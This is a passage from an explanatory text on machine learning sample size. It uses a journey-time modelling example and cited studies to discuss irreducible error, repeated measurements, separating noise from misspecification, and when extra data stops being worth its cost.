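More cases of the same kind reduce estimation error, but they can't reduce the error that would remain with unlimited data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reports a learning curve on up to 3 million cases, and births remained hard to predict. Much of the remaining error probably comes from things that the registers don't record or that nobody could know in advance. For the survey part of the study, the researchers recovered missing outcomes by linking people's answers to the registers, which increased the training sample from 987 to 1,688 without surveying more people.

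New variables can reduce irreducible error, as recording rain did for the journey models. Each one also adds at least one parameter, which in least squares raises the estimation error by about 1/n of the noise variance. With 2,000 journeys, adding a variable to a linear model lowers its expected error if the variable explains more than about 1/2,000 of the remaining variance. The agency can record rain for the pilot journeys first and compare the errors with and without it before paying to record it for 40,000.

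Sampling a wider range of inputs reveals misspecification. Suppose journey time is a quadratic function of distance, and the distances in the sample are spread evenly over some range. The mean squared error of the best straight line is then proportional to the fourth power of the range's width. Doubling the width multiplies the line's approximation error by 16 and, by the crossover formula, divides the crossover sample size by about 16. If the agency plans to use its model for long journeys but the pilot contains only city trips, a straight line could look adequate. Adding 50 long journeys could reveal the curvature even when adding a thousand more city trips might not.

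Repeated measurements help when the recorded outcome is unreliable, for example when radiologists disagree about a scan. *Approximate label symmetries improve data efficiency* (2026) notes that noisy or inconsistent labels raise the floor of the learning curve. If the label errors are random with mean zero, a model can average them out over many training cases, but errors in the test labels still raise its measured error, so part of the rise in the floor is only apparent.

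For training data, the agency has to weigh repeats against new cases. Let s² be the noise variance of one measurement and v the variance that the inputs can't explain even with perfect measurement. With k measurements per case, estimation error is proportional to v + s²/k divided by the number of cases. If recruiting a case costs A and each measurement costs M, the best number of measurements per case is

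k = √(s²·A/(v·M))

If s² is four times v and recruiting a case costs nine times as much as a measurement, the best design takes six measurements per case. If recruiting new cases is free, one measurement per case is best. Psychologists who study gambles are close to this second situation, since a computer can generate new choice problems for free and each problem is one data point.

In *SpiderNets*, Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how frightening people would find 313 spider-related images, with about 43 ratings per image. They estimated that the averaged ratings were reliable enough to allow an R² of about 0.97, but their best predictions reached only 0.66, so more ratings of the same images would hardly help. The transformers' learning curves were also nearly flat at about 300 images. But Pegler and colleagues fitted exponential curves, which assume that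 performance levels off quickly, so thousands of new images might still improve predictions slowly.

### Telling noise from misspecification

When a theory predicts someone's choices badly, either the theory is wrong or the person chooses inconsistently. Repeating the same choice can show how consistent people are. But this doesn't work well when people learn from the outcomes of their choices, because their experience is different on every trial.

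Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, use a flexible network as a stand-in for the best possible predictor. Their recurrent network predicts each of a person's choices from the earlier ones. If it predicts much better than a theoretical model of choice, the theoretical model is probably misspecified for that person. If it does no better, the theoretical model's remaining error is probably noise.

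The test used 300 simulated players of a reward-learning task, 100 for each of three decision rules. It assumed that researchers knew only one of the rules and had to identify which players were following another. The comparison with the recurrent network classified 86 per cent of players correctly. Using logistic regression as the flexible model reduced this to 70 per cent, because it could not approximate the rules as well.

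Ger and colleagues also recorded how long they could train the network on each player's data before it began to overfit. Overfitting began earlier for noisier players, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. Measuring when it begins doesn't require a separate test set, so this method suits short experiments. But the timing also depends on the number of trials and the size of the network, so researchers can use it only to rank people who completed the same number of trials.

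In real data from 54 people, a standard theory predicted choices less well for participants with lower IQ scores. The network did not narrow this difference, and it began to overfit earlier on their data. Ger and colleagues provisionally conclude that these participants chose more noisily, and that the theory was no more misspecified for them than for others. The journal's editors wrote that the method needs more work before researchers can rely on it in real experiments.

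Neither outcome of the comparison is conclusive. A network trained on a few hundred choices has estimation error, so it may fail to outperform a theory that is wrong. Pretraining, which Ger and colleagues used for this comparison, reduces that risk. A network could also outperform a theory that correctly describes how people learn, if the theory uses the same parameters for everyone. Katahira (2025) points out in *Excessive Flexibility?* that recurrent networks can adapt to individual differences as they process a person's choices.

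### When to stop

Extrapolated learning curves can show when another case is no longer worth its cost. Suppose that lowering the agency's error rate by 0.01 is worth $20,000 over the life of the model, and that each extra journey costs $1 to record. At sample size n, one more journey lowers the flexible model's error, 0.10 + 2/√n, by about 1/n^1.5. A reduction of 1 in the error rate would be worth $2 million at the same price, so the last journey just pays for itself when

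2,000,000/n^1.5 = 1

which gives n = 15,900. Going on to 40,000 journeys to reach an error of 0.11 would cost another $24,000 for an improvement worth about $12,000.

The agency also has to compare this plan with using the hand-specified model and collecting no more data. Expanding the sample from 2,000 to 15,900 journeys costs $13,900. The flexible model's error would then be 0.116, compared with 0.125 for the hand-specified model. That improvement is worth about $18,300, so the plan's net gain is about $4,400.

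If each journey costs $1.50, the benefit of adding one more falls to its cost at n = 12,100. Reaching that size would cost $15,200, but the improvement over the hand-specified model would be worth only $13,700, so the agency should keep the hand-specified model. The journeys between 2,000 and 6,400 bring no benefit by themselves, because the flexible model still performs worse over that range, and the later journeys don't bring enough benefit to make up for the cost of these earlier ones.

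This decision is less sensitive to the floor than the forecast for 0.11 was. At $1 per journey and a sample of 15,900, a floor of 0.095 would raise the gain from $4,400 to about $8,400, and a floor of 0.105 would reduce it to almost nothing.

Collecting data in rounds limits the possible loss. The flexible model's error should be about 0.122 at 8,000 journeys. If the agency pauses there and finds that the error is still 0.130, it can stop after spending $6,000 instead of $13,900. Each round has fixed costs, such as organising drivers to record new video, so very small rounds are wasteful. The agency should also add some of the new journeys to the test set, because 2,000 test journeys are too few to distinguish an error of 0.122 from 0.130 reliably.
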